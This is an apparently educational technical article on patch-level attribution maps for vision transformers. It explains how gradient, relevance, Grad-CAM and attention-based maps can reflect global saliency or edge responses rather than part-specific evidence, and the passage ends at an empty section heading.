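# Global Saliency and Edge Responses in Patch-Level Attribution Maps of Vision Transformers

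## Vision transformers, attribution maps and three things a map can show

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, keeps one vector per patch, and mixes information between the vectors before making a prediction. An attribution map, a common way to explain such a prediction, gives every patch or pixel a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the image. People use these maps to check, for instance, whether a bird classifier relies on the beak or on the branch behind the bird.

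A bright spot over a bird's beak in an attribution map may mean that the model relies on the beak. It may also appear because the map highlights the whole bird regardless of which output it is supposed to explain, or because it highlights the bird's outline against the sky. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a vision transformer moves information between patches and what each kind of map computes.

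### One image through ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the standard vision transformer design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. Much of the work on attribution maps uses this model.

A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, also of length 768, called the patch token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, because nothing else in the token records where its patch came from. It then puts one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token belongs to no patch and brings the total to 197 tokens.

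Each layer has two steps. The first is self-attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. The layer computes three projections of every token (a query, a key and a value), compares all queries with all keys, and turns the results into weights:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

Row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$ holds 197 positive weights that sum to one, and token $i$ receives the average of all the value vectors under those weights. Twelve such computations, called heads, run side by side in each layer, so one image produces 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices. The second step is a small two-layer network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to their input instead of replacing it, which is what the term residual connection means. With LN for a normalization that rescales each token,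 a layer computes

$$z'=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z))+z,\qquad z_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))+z'$$

where MSA is the 12-headed attention. After the last layer the output head, a single linear layer in a fine-tuned classifier, takes the class token and returns one score per class, known as a logit. For ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs, there are 1,000 of them. The head ignores the 196 final patch tokens.

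Attention is global from the first layer, so a patch token soon holds information from other patches as well as its own. This transfer is called token mixing, and *SAP-ViT* (2026), which describes a classifier for medical images, notes that the final patch tokens may carry such mixed information. The residual connections preserve some link between a token and its original patch, but the architecture does not fix how strong that link is. The token in position 57 stays there through all 12 layers, and a map draws its score over patch 57 regardless of which patches the token's information came from.

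### Eight ways to compute a map

An attribution map is a list of scores for how much each part of an image $x$ contributed to a single number, the target $y$. The target may be the logit of one class, the similarity between the image and a caption, or the activation of one internal feature. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) defines the map as one real number per pixel, but for a vision transformer it is often one number per patch, $s_1,\dots,s_{196}$. There is no agreed formula for contribution, so attribution methods calculate it differently.

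The oldest family uses derivatives. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, write the plain gradient map as

$$s_p=\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

which is how fast the target changes when pixel value $p$ changes slightly. Input times gradient multiplies that slope by the input itself. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, give the version for a patch, summed over the numbers $j$ that describe it:

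$$s_i=\sum_j x_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,j}}$$

For a linear model this returns exactly the term that each patch adds to the output; for anything else it is an approximation, and the factor $x$ is one way in which edges get into a map. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the real one:

$$s_p=(x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,da$$

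The scores then add up to the difference in target between the two images.

AttnLRP belongs nearby. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The guiding rule is conservation: as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) puts it, the contributions in every layer sum to the logit. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a compact form that closely follows AttnLRP,

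$$s=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x\,y$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is input times gradient again, except that the backward pass follows altered rules at the nonlinearities, the attention steps and the normalizations.

Two further families work on tokens inside the model. Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose layers output grids of features. On a vision transformer one picks a matrix $F$ with a row for each patch token and a column for each feature, and computes

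$$w_k=\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{ik}},\qquad s_i=\max\Big(0,\sum_k w_kF_{ik}\Big)$$

A patch scores high when its token is strong in features that, averaged over the image, push the target up. Patch decoding skips derivatives altogether. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, describe it as treating each patch token as if it were the class token at the final layer: apply the output head to it and read off the logit of the class,

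$$s_i=w_c\cdot z_i+b_c$$

with $w_c$ and $b_c$ the head's weights and offset for class $c$, leaving out the final normalization. The score is what the model would output for $c$ if that patch token stood in the class token's place. Training fits the head to the class token only, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that the scores mean anything on a patch token.

The last two families start from the attention matrices. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies through the layers:

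$$R^{(l)}=\big(0.5\,\bar A^{(l)}+0.5\,I\big)\,R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

The map is the class token's row of the last $R$. It estimates how much of each patch would reach the class token if attention alone moved information and layers combined linearly.

Gradient-weighted attention keeps this chain of matrices and changes what goes into it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiply the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention entry by a relevance score for that entry, drop the negative products and average over heads. A few months later Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance score with the attention weight itself:

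$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean}_h\big(\nabla A\odot A\big)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

In words, a patch counts when the class token draws on it through attention links that raise the class score. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, go a step further and drop the attention weights, so that the positive gradient is itself the map:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{12\cdot197}\sum_{h,j}\left(\frac{\partial y^{(l)}}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ji}}\right)^{+}$$

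This measures how much the class score would rise if tokens gave patch $i$ more attention. LeGrad computes a separate score $y^{(l)}$ at each layer $l$ by applying the classifier to the average of that layer's tokens, and differentiates that score. Most of these scores are not the model's actual output.

(Perturbation methods form a further family. They cover parts of the image, record how the target changes, and need no access to the model's internals.)

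Seven of the eight families above include the target class in their formula, so they can in principle give different maps for "goldfinch" and "siskin". The exception is rollout, which uses only attention matrices. These depend on the image and the weights, so rollout gives the same map for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) draws the same contrast between rollout and Grad-CAM. Including the class in the formula does not guarantee different maps, however. Chefer and colleagues observed in 2020 that many methods in practice produce nearly the same map for every class, even when the image contains several objects.

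### From 196 scores to a smooth picture

A patch-level map has 196 scores, and the image has 50,176 pixels. To overlay the map on the image, software arranges the scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it. Mehri and colleagues use nearest-neighbour enlargement, which paints each patch as a flat 16 by 16 pixel square. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues uses bilinear interpolation, which blends scores between the centres of neighbouring patches and produces the soft, rounded blobs familiar from published figures.

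The roundness comes from the interpolation and carries no information about the model. No patch-level map can locate anything more finely than the patch grid. For example, a 2 by 2 block of patches with score 1, surrounded by patches with score 0, covers 32 by 32 pixels. After bilinear enlargement, the coloured area spans 48 by 48 pixels, more than twice the area, and its faded edges can seem to fit a curved beak or an ear.

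The software then usually rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. The strongest patch therefore gets the hottest colour whether its raw score was large or small, and a nearly flat map can look as sharply peaked as one whose raw scores differ widely.

### One method name, many maps

So far each family has had one formula, but a name such as "Grad-CAM" leaves most of the computation unspecified, because a vision transformer has no single object that corresponds to a convolutional feature grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a layer where $F$ can be taken: the tokens after the first normalization, the attention matrix, the outputs of the separate heads, the tokens after the second normalization, the MLP's output, and the tokens as they leave the layer. The weights $w_k$ can come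 from the average gradient over patch tokens or from the gradient at the class token alone. Six places, two weightings and 12 layers make 144 maps, and the raw attention of the class token in each layer adds 12 more; the audit describes the total as "well over 100".

Wall and colleagues drew these maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which a standard ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where maps weighted by patch-token gradients were nearly blank because the classification head uses only the class token. After the last attention step, the patch tokens cannot affect the output, so their gradients are zero. This one photograph shows that the choice of variant matters, but it cannot show which variant is most faithful,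 and the audit does not try to establish that.

Some Grad-CAM variants are effectively different methods. Suppose $F$ is the tokens leaving the last layer, weighted by the class token's gradient. With a linear head, and ignoring the final normalization, that gradient is $w_c$. The map is then $\max(0, w_c\cdot z_i)$, which is patch decoding without the offset and with negative scores set to zero. Published work varies this much. Nishankar and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to patch tokens from the final block. For the Grad-CAM baseline in their 2020 comparison, Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer because it worked best for them. The widely used software library pytorch-grad-cam takes the tokens after a layer's first normalization.

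Readers usually cannot find out which version they are looking at. The audit covers 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and only 26 of them, about 15%, justify their version or name the one they follow. Of the rest, 101 cite only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cite only the software library, 13 cite nothing, and 18 mention a work that justifies an adaptation without saying that they used it. The papers come from a keyword search in April 2026 over three open collections (the Computer Vision Foundation's archive, NeurIPS and *IEEE Access*), so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Still, "we used Grad-CAM" is not enough to reproduce a map, and it leaves authors free to pick the most convincing picture out of a hundred or more.

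### Global saliency, edge responses and part-grounded evidence

Whatever the formula, a map that is bright over a beak may be one of three things.

A map shows global saliency when it marks the whole prominent object, whatever class or part one asks about. The marked area follows the object's silhouette, the region the object covers in the image. An edge response is a pattern of high scores where brightness or colour changes sharply. The longest such edge is often the object's outline, the boundary of its silhouette, but a fold in a wing or a twig in the background can also produce an edge response. Part-grounded evidence is stricter because it requires both that the scores concentrate on a part and that altering the part's content changes the target. A map alone can show only that the first condition is met.

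Researchers differ on which of the three a map should show. Chefer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it is unclear whether an explanation should contain every pixel of the object, which appeals to human viewers and helps later tasks such as segmentation, or only the sparse locations that lead the model to choose the predicted label. Their benchmarks, like those of Bousselham and colleagues, include overlap with a hand-drawn mask of the object. A map that matches the object's silhouette exactly gets a perfect score on that measure. This is reasonable for judging whether a map locates the object, but little help for judging whether it shows the importance of a particular part, such as a bird's beak.

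Global saliency and edge responses are confounds for claims about a part because either can give the part a high score even if the model doesn't use it. A beak is inside the silhouette, so any map that fills the silhouette scores it highly. Beaks, ears, tails and wheels also tend to stick out, so any map that traces the outline scores them highly too.

Such maps can still be accurate. A map that fills the silhouette is accurate if the classifier adds up weak evidence from plumage all over the bird's body, and a bright outline is accurate if the classifier recognises the bird by its outline against the sky. But the attribution method can also produce the same pictures, as when rollout ignores the class or a formula multiplies by the input. A silhouette or an outline therefore has at least two possible explanations, the model's behaviour and the method, and neither supports the claim that the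 model relied on the beak.

### A running example

To illustrate the difference, suppose a ViT-B/16 is given an image of a bird against a plain sky, and the target is the logit of the bird's species. The bird covers 40 of the 196 patches, in a six-by-seven block with two corners missing. Twenty of the 40 lie on the boundary and 20 in the interior. Only the beak distinguishes the bird from one closely related species. It fills a two-by-two block at the side of the bird, with two patches on the boundary and two just inside.

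The table shows where each map's total score falls for three idealised maps and a uniform baseline, which gives every patch the same score. The silhouette map gives a score of 1 to all 40 bird patches and 0 to the sky. The edge map gives 1 to the 20 boundary patches and 0 to everything else. The part map gives 1 to the four beak patches only.

| Map | Patches with score 1 | Share on the bird | Share on the boundary | Share on the beak |
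|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 196 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Silhouette | 40 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Edge | 20 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Part | 4 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The silhouette map and the edge map both put 10% of their score on the beak, about five times the uniform share, so that ratio alone doesn't show that a map singles out the beak. Looking only at the beak in the heatmap doesn't help either. Under the silhouette map, all four beak patches have the hottest colour, as they do under the part map. Under the edge map, two of them do, and bilinear enlargement spreads that colour into the other two. Telling the maps apart requires looking at the other 36 bird patches.

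Real maps rarely show only one of these patterns. A map might show a silhouette with a brighter outline and some extra weight on the beak, and a reader would then need to check whether the beak has more weight than the silhouette and outline patterns would produce.

Even a clean map does not establish what the model does. Suppose the method returns the silhouette map, but the model tells the species apart by the beak alone. The map is wrong about 36 patches, though a user who points to the bright beak happens to be right. If the model has instead never learned to use the beak and adds up evidence from plumage in all 40 patches, the same map is accurate and the user is wrong. Swapping the beak for that of the related species would distinguish the two cases, because the target would drop in the first and hardly change in the second.

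## Why attribution maps trace edges

### Multiplying by the input

Outlines get into an attribution map most directly through the formula used to compute it. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and AttnLRP all multiply some kind of slope by the pixel values, which already contain the outlines.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much of an image remains visible in the product of input and gradient when the gradient contains no information. They kept each ImageNet photograph $x$ fixed, drew random vectors $u$ and $v$ to stand in for the gradient, and compared the products $x\odot u$ and $x\odot v$. The products stayed similar even when the random vectors were very different. Methods that approximate input times gradient could therefore, in the paper's words, "mostly return the input" when gradients look noisy, as they tend to.

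The size of the score at pixel $p$ is $|x_p|\,|u_p|$. The random factor $|u_p|$ has the same average everywhere, so the average size of the score is proportional to $|x_p|$. A patch-level map adds up 768 signed products $x_p u_p$ per patch, which partly cancel because their signs are random. The typical size of the sum is $\sigma\lVert x_i\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the random gradient and $\lVert x_i\rVert$ is the length of the patch's pixel vector. If the plain sky has pixel value 0.5 after the usual normalization and the bird has −1.5, a bird patch typically scores three times as high as a sky patch, even though no model is involved. With the two values exchanged, the sky patches would score higher.

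Multiplying by the input copies the image's brightness into the map, which is more likely to produce a silhouette than an edge response. The outline is visible because the map's brightness changes sharply there, even if the outline scores no higher than the rest. For integrated gradients, the result also depends on the reference image. With a black reference, a black pixel scores exactly zero, so a black beak disappears from the map however much the model relies on it.

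*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) also traces the problem to the multiplier. Because the multiplier does not depend on the model's parameters, integrated gradients does badly when researchers randomize a model's weights. The same applies to input times gradient, DeepLift and Gradient SHAP.

The product of the gradient and the input can still be correct, and for a linear model it is exact. If a linear model has random weights, its gradient, which equals the weights, looks like white noise, and the product looks like a noisy copy of the photograph. Both describe the model correctly. Any map of contributions will look somewhat like the image. The information about the model is in the map's signs and in its departures from the image's brightness, and a heatmap of absolute values hides the signs.

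### Edges from a one-layer convolution

Edges can also appear when nothing multiplies by the input. The clearest derivation comes from convolutional networks, the standard design for vision before transformers. A convolution slides one small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the smallest such network possible: one 3 by 3 filter $w$, then a ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero), then a sum over all positions. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the filter's output is zero or more (the unit is active) and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

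$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

The gradient at a pixel depends only on the pattern of active units in the surrounding 3 by 3 square, not directly on the pixel's own brightness. In a uniform region all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge only some are active and the gradient changes.

In one dimension, suppose the filter computes $2x_{i-1}+x_i-2x_{i+1}$ on a row of pixels that steps from dark to bright and continues unchanged beyond both ends. The gradient at pixel $i$ is then $2a_{i+1}+a_i-2a_{i-1}$.

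| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat stretches, although one is five times as bright as the other, and the largest values are at the step. This is a true edge response, produced by the architecture and the image, because the filter has learned nothing.

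This explanation is also limited in scope. If the row steps from bright to dark instead, every unit in the filter stays active and the gradient is 1 throughout, so the edge does not appear in the gradient. A network needs several filters to catch edges in all directions. Adebayo and colleagues say only that the explanation may extend to many stacked layers.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

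Guided backpropagation, an older method that became popular for its crisp pictures, changes how the gradient passes backward through a ReLU. An ordinary gradient stops at units that were inactive on the image. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the result is approximately the input image, whichever class one asks about. Consider one small piece $q$ of the image and many random filters, each active on $q$ when $w\cdot q>0$. The active filters lean towards $q$. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average is

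$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot q>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

with $c$ the standard deviation of the weights. The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters with random positive and negative weights from the layer above, so the common direction cancels and noise remains. Guided backpropagation throws the negative weights away. The common direction survives, and the method draws $q$. Doing this at every position redraws the picture.

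Small filters matter as much as the altered ReLU rule. By the proof's estimate, a network with filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours needs at most on the order of a thousand of them to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes the whole image as input, needs far more units. Nie and colleagues tested one with 70,000 hidden units on an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and it still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

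Guided backpropagation recovers the full image from an untrained network but only part of it from a trained one. A trained network's first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so parts of the image without edges tend to disappear. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional classifier, the map lost more of the image as Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into more of the convolutional layers. Whether the final dense layers had trained or random weights made almost no difference. The researchers also compared the maps with the output of a crude edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. The two looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation removed some background that the detector kept. It is therefore not quite an edge detector, because the edges it keeps depend on the learned filters. However, these filters are the same for every class, so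 the remaining edges provide little information about any particular class.

Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people can read their own expectations into a map. An edge detector uses no model, yet its output can highlight the features that seem relevant to a prediction. For example, someone who expects the classifier to use a bird's beak will find the beak outlined in the edge detector's output.

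### What carries over to a transformer

The argument about the input factor applies fully to vision transformers because it depends on multiplication, not architecture. The other two derivations apply only in part.

A vision transformer does begin with a convolution. The patch embedding applies 768 filters of 16 by 16 pixels, moved 16 pixels at a time so that their positions never overlap. For the pixels $x_i$ of patch $i$, the gradient is

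$$\nabla_{x_i}y=W^{\top}g_i$$

where $W$ is the embedding matrix and $g_i$ is the gradient at the patch token. Every patch uses the same $W$, so the pixel gradient inside any patch is a mixture of the same 768 patterns, and $g_i$ sets the proportions. The one-layer derivation needs units that switch on and off from one pixel to the next, and the embedding has no such units. It therefore gives no reason to expect the gradient to follow a contour inside a patch. Patches on the outline may still get larger gradients than their neighbours, but that depends on $g_i$, and so on everything the later layers have learned.

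Guided backpropagation also transfers poorly to vision transformers. They typically use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and self-attention connects every patch with every other, which is closer to the fully connected case where recovery failed. The number of filters in the proof's estimate also grows in proportion to filter size, so it is about 28 times as large for a 16 by 16 patch as for a 3 by 3 filter.

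*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) provides direct evidence that transformer gradients need not follow edges. It measured the correlation between the size of the class gradient at each pixel and the strength of the image edge there, both on a log scale, over 10,000 ImageNet images. The model was Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. After ordinary training the correlation was −0.45, so the gradient tended to be larger in flat regions than at edges. After adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, it was +0.56. Training with a penalty on large gradients and no altered images also gave +0.56.

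All three cases used the same architecture and test images, so neither can explain the change of sign. In this transformer, edge-following gradients result from training. The exact figures may not transfer to patch-level maps or to ViT-B/16, because the result is for pixels in Swin. Still, it is evidence against assuming that gradients trace edges in a transformer because they do in a small convolutional network. When an ordinary transformer's input-times-gradient map shows a crisp bird, the input factor is the first explanation to consider.

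### The patch grid

Transformer maps have straight edges that correspond to nothing in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared gradient-based maps for two convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16, all fine-tuned on the same photographs, and only the transformer's maps showed a consistent patchwork. The equation above explains why. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch boundary may have the same colour, but they feed different tokens, so the gradient can jump between them. Inside one patch, scores summed over colour channels often look nearly uniform.

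Coarser feature grids produce larger blocks. Nishankar and colleagues found square blocks in Grad-CAM maps of Swin and PVT-v2, two transformers whose token grids shrink with depth. Both models end in a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The benchmark also reports the observation, without measurements, that pixel gradients on Swin had a finer texture aligned with the attention windows.

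A patch boundary that happens to run along a wing in the photograph looks like an edge response. Shifting the photograph moves the wing but not the patch grid, which makes it possible to remove the grid's effect from the attribution map.

### How DAVE removes the grid

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, use this difference in a method that produces pixel-level maps for vision transformers. It starts by splitting the gradient. Most steps in a transformer can be written as $F(X)=L(X)X+B$, in which a linear map $L(X)$ acts on the tokens $X$ but itself depends on them. In attention, for instance, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, the derivative in a direction $H$ is

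$$DF(X)[H]=\underbrace{L(X)H}_{\text{effective transformation}}+\underbrace{\big(DL(X)[H]\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

GELU computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope is the sum of the effective part, $\Phi(x)$, and the variation, $x\,\Phi'(x)$. At $x=1$ these are 0.84 and 0.24, so the full slope is 1.08.

DAVE keeps only the effective transformation, on the grounds that the variation amplifies tiny changes in the input and makes maps unstable. The software runs the usual forward pass but blocks the gradient from flowing through the attention weights, normalization factors and activation gates. But a pixel can affect the output by changing where the model attends, and the discarded term contains that effect. If the beak matters because it draws the class token's attention to the head, DAVE's derivative leaves out that effect.

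The effective transformation still shows the patch grid, so DAVE averages over altered copies of the image. Each copy gets a random rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to 10% of the image's width and height, a mirror flip half the time, and random noise. DAVE computes the effective transformation for each copy, undoes the rotation, shift and flip, and averages the 50 results. In a 224-pixel image the shift can reach 22 pixels, which is more than one patch, so the grid lands in a different place each time and averages out. Features that move with the image line up again and remain in the average. Finally, DAVE multiplies the average by the original image.

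Wróbel and colleagues tested localization in two ways. The grid test joins four images of different classes into a two-by-two mosaic and measures the share of positive score that falls in the correct quarter; a uniform map gets 25%. The box test, an energy-based pointing game, measures the share of positive score inside the labelled object's bounding box. They compared their method with six others, and the table gives the best of those six for each model. DeiT and DeiT-III are vision transformers with improved training recipes, and DINO learned its features without labels.

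| Model | Grid test, DAVE | Grid test, best other | Box test, DAVE | Box test, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 60.2% | 58.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 65.8% | 53.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 82.3% |

A plain edge detector does not use class information, so in the grid test it would spread its response over all four images and score about 25% on average. DAVE scores 51% to 66%, so it does more than detect edges. Within the correct quarter, though, the test does not distinguish a response to a beak from a response to an outline. Neither does the box test, on which the silhouette map and the edge map of the running example would both score 100%.

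For the deletion test, Wróbel and colleagues set pixels to zero, starting with the lowest scores, and tracked the probability of the target class. DAVE's curves were the flattest on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, meaning the model kept its prediction longest. This shows that DAVE gives low scores to pixels the model does not need, as a good silhouette map would. The input factor may also help a little, because a pixel whose value is already near zero gets a small score, and setting it to zero hardly changes the image. Input times gradient has the same advantage and did worse, so this cannot fully explain DAVE's result.

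### Why the averaging leaves image edges in place

DAVE's filter keeps whatever is equivariant, meaning that it moves with the image. Image edges do exactly that. Let $M(x)$ be the output of an ideal edge detector and $\tau$ a small shift or rotation. Then $M(\tau x)=\tau M(x)$, and averaging over $T$ altered copies gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t^{-1}M(\tau_t x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(x)=M(x)$$

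Averaging leaves the edge map unchanged, apart from small errors in resampling pixels. Wróbel and colleagues prove the more general result that averaging preserves equivariant components exactly. It therefore also preserves any part of the effective transformation that follows contours regardless of their importance. The added noise may hide faint edges, but a dark bird against a bright sky has a strong edge.

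The last step then multiplies the averaged transformation by the input image. If the transformation were perfectly flat over the bird, the product there would be a constant times the image and would show every feather. The random-vector experiment does not apply directly here, because DAVE's average is much smoother than noise. But any detail in the final map that is finer than this smooth average must come from the input. The step-by-step pictures in *DAVE* all include multiplication by the input, so they cannot show how much detail the transformation itself has. A picture of the average before multiplication would show this.

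Multiplying the effective transformation by the input makes sense because the transformation acts on the input, so the product measures how much each pixel value contributes, as in the linear model. Wróbel and colleagues count "contours" among the class-relevant structures that DAVE preserves. They may be right, but removing the patch grid is not evidence that contours are class-relevant.

### When an outline is real evidence

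A bright outline is accurate if the model classifies by shape. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin model with a term that rewarded alignment between class gradients and image edges. Its accuracy under a standard suite of adversarial attacks was 35%, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 56% after adversarial training. Aligning the gradients with edges changed how the model behaved, so edge-following gradients can reflect something real about a model. However, such gradients do not show that the model recognises shapes, because the edges include feather texture and background twigs as well as outlines.

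Editing the image can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose someone redraws the bird's outline to match a related species but keeps the plumage and the contrast against the sky the same. A method that only traces edges will highlight the new outline as brightly as the old one. The model's score for the original species should fall if the model relies on the outline, but hardly change if it relies on plumage. Lowering the contrast between bird and sky is a weaker test, because a model that recognises shapes may still recognise a fainter outline. The edit should also look natural, or the score may fall because the image looks strange.

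If the edit lowers the score, the outline matters to the model, but the attribution method could still highlight outlines for every model. Testing the method requires a second model whose score doesn't fall after the same edit. If both models' maps are equally bright along the outline, the brightness can't be used to tell which model uses shape. The plain gradient's response to edges can at least vary between models, since its correlation with edges changed sign between two trainings of the same architecture.

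A model that relies on the bird's outline does not necessarily rely on the beak in particular. The beak takes up two of the 20 boundary patches, so if shape evidence were spread evenly and added up, redrawing only the beak would cause about a tenth of the drop caused by redrawing the whole outline. A claim that the model relies on the beak in particular requires a larger drop than that, and a larger drop than redrawing a similar length of the back or tail causes.

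## Why attention gives the same whole-object map for every query

Maps built from attention weights alone often show the whole bird, and the input factor cannot explain the silhouette because these maps use neither pixel values nor gradients. Each row of an attention matrix is a map of what one token, the query, attends to, so one head in one layer of ViT-B/16 gives 197 maps of the same photograph. In the later layers of many models, these maps are almost identical.

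### Attention collapse

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. One, MoCo v3, used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs. The other, SimMIM, used masked-image training, which hides some patches and trains the model to reconstruct them.

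In MoCo's later layers, two query patches from different places in the image had nearly the same attention map, and the map had the shape of the object. The heads also resembled one another. Park and colleagues call this attention collapse and report that most of the collapsed maps follow object boundaries. In SimMIM, different queries had different maps, each covering mainly nearby patches and similar-looking ones. Other contrastive and masked-image models differed in the same way.

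In a fully collapsed layer, a query from a patch of empty sky returns the same bird-shaped map as a query from the beak. If the class token's row shows the same map, the map is not specific to the token used for the prediction. One can check this by plotting a background patch's row of the attention matrix next to the class token's row.

### A measure of collapse

Park and colleagues measured collapse with normalized mutual information (NMI), which captures how much the choice of query tells one about where the attention goes. Pick a query $q$ at random from $N$ tokens, then pick a key $k$ with probability equal to its attention weight $A_{qk}$. The joint probability is $p(q,k)=A_{qk}/N$, and

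$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},\qquad I(q,k)=\sum_{q,k}p(q,k)\log\frac{p(q,k)}{p(q)\,p(k)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $q$ or $k$ taken alone. Suppose there are two queries and two keys, a bird patch and a sky patch. If both queries put 0.8 on the bird and 0.2 on the sky, the joint probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Each equals $p(q)\,p(k)$, so every logarithm is zero and so is the NMI.

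| Query 1 (bird, sky) | Query 2 (bird, sky) | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

As the second row of the table shows, NMI is zero whenever all queries give the same map, even if that map is blank. A low value means only that the map does not depend on the query, so one still has to look at the map to see whether it covers the object.

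MoCo's NMI was far below SimMIM's in the later layers. *UNIP* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in a small DINO model. The model's attention was local in layer 5, mixed in layer 9 and nearly identical for all queries in layer 12, where NMI was close to zero. Supervised classifiers showed a similar progression, so collapse also matters for the models whose class scores people usually want to explain.

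There are exceptions in both directions. MoCo's third layer contained a few heads with an NMI near 1. *Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024) presents a masked-image method whose NMI stays near zero. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned SimMIM to classify images, the NMI of its later layers dropped significantly. A classifier built on masked-image training therefore may not have varied attention maps.

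### Shape, texture and frequency

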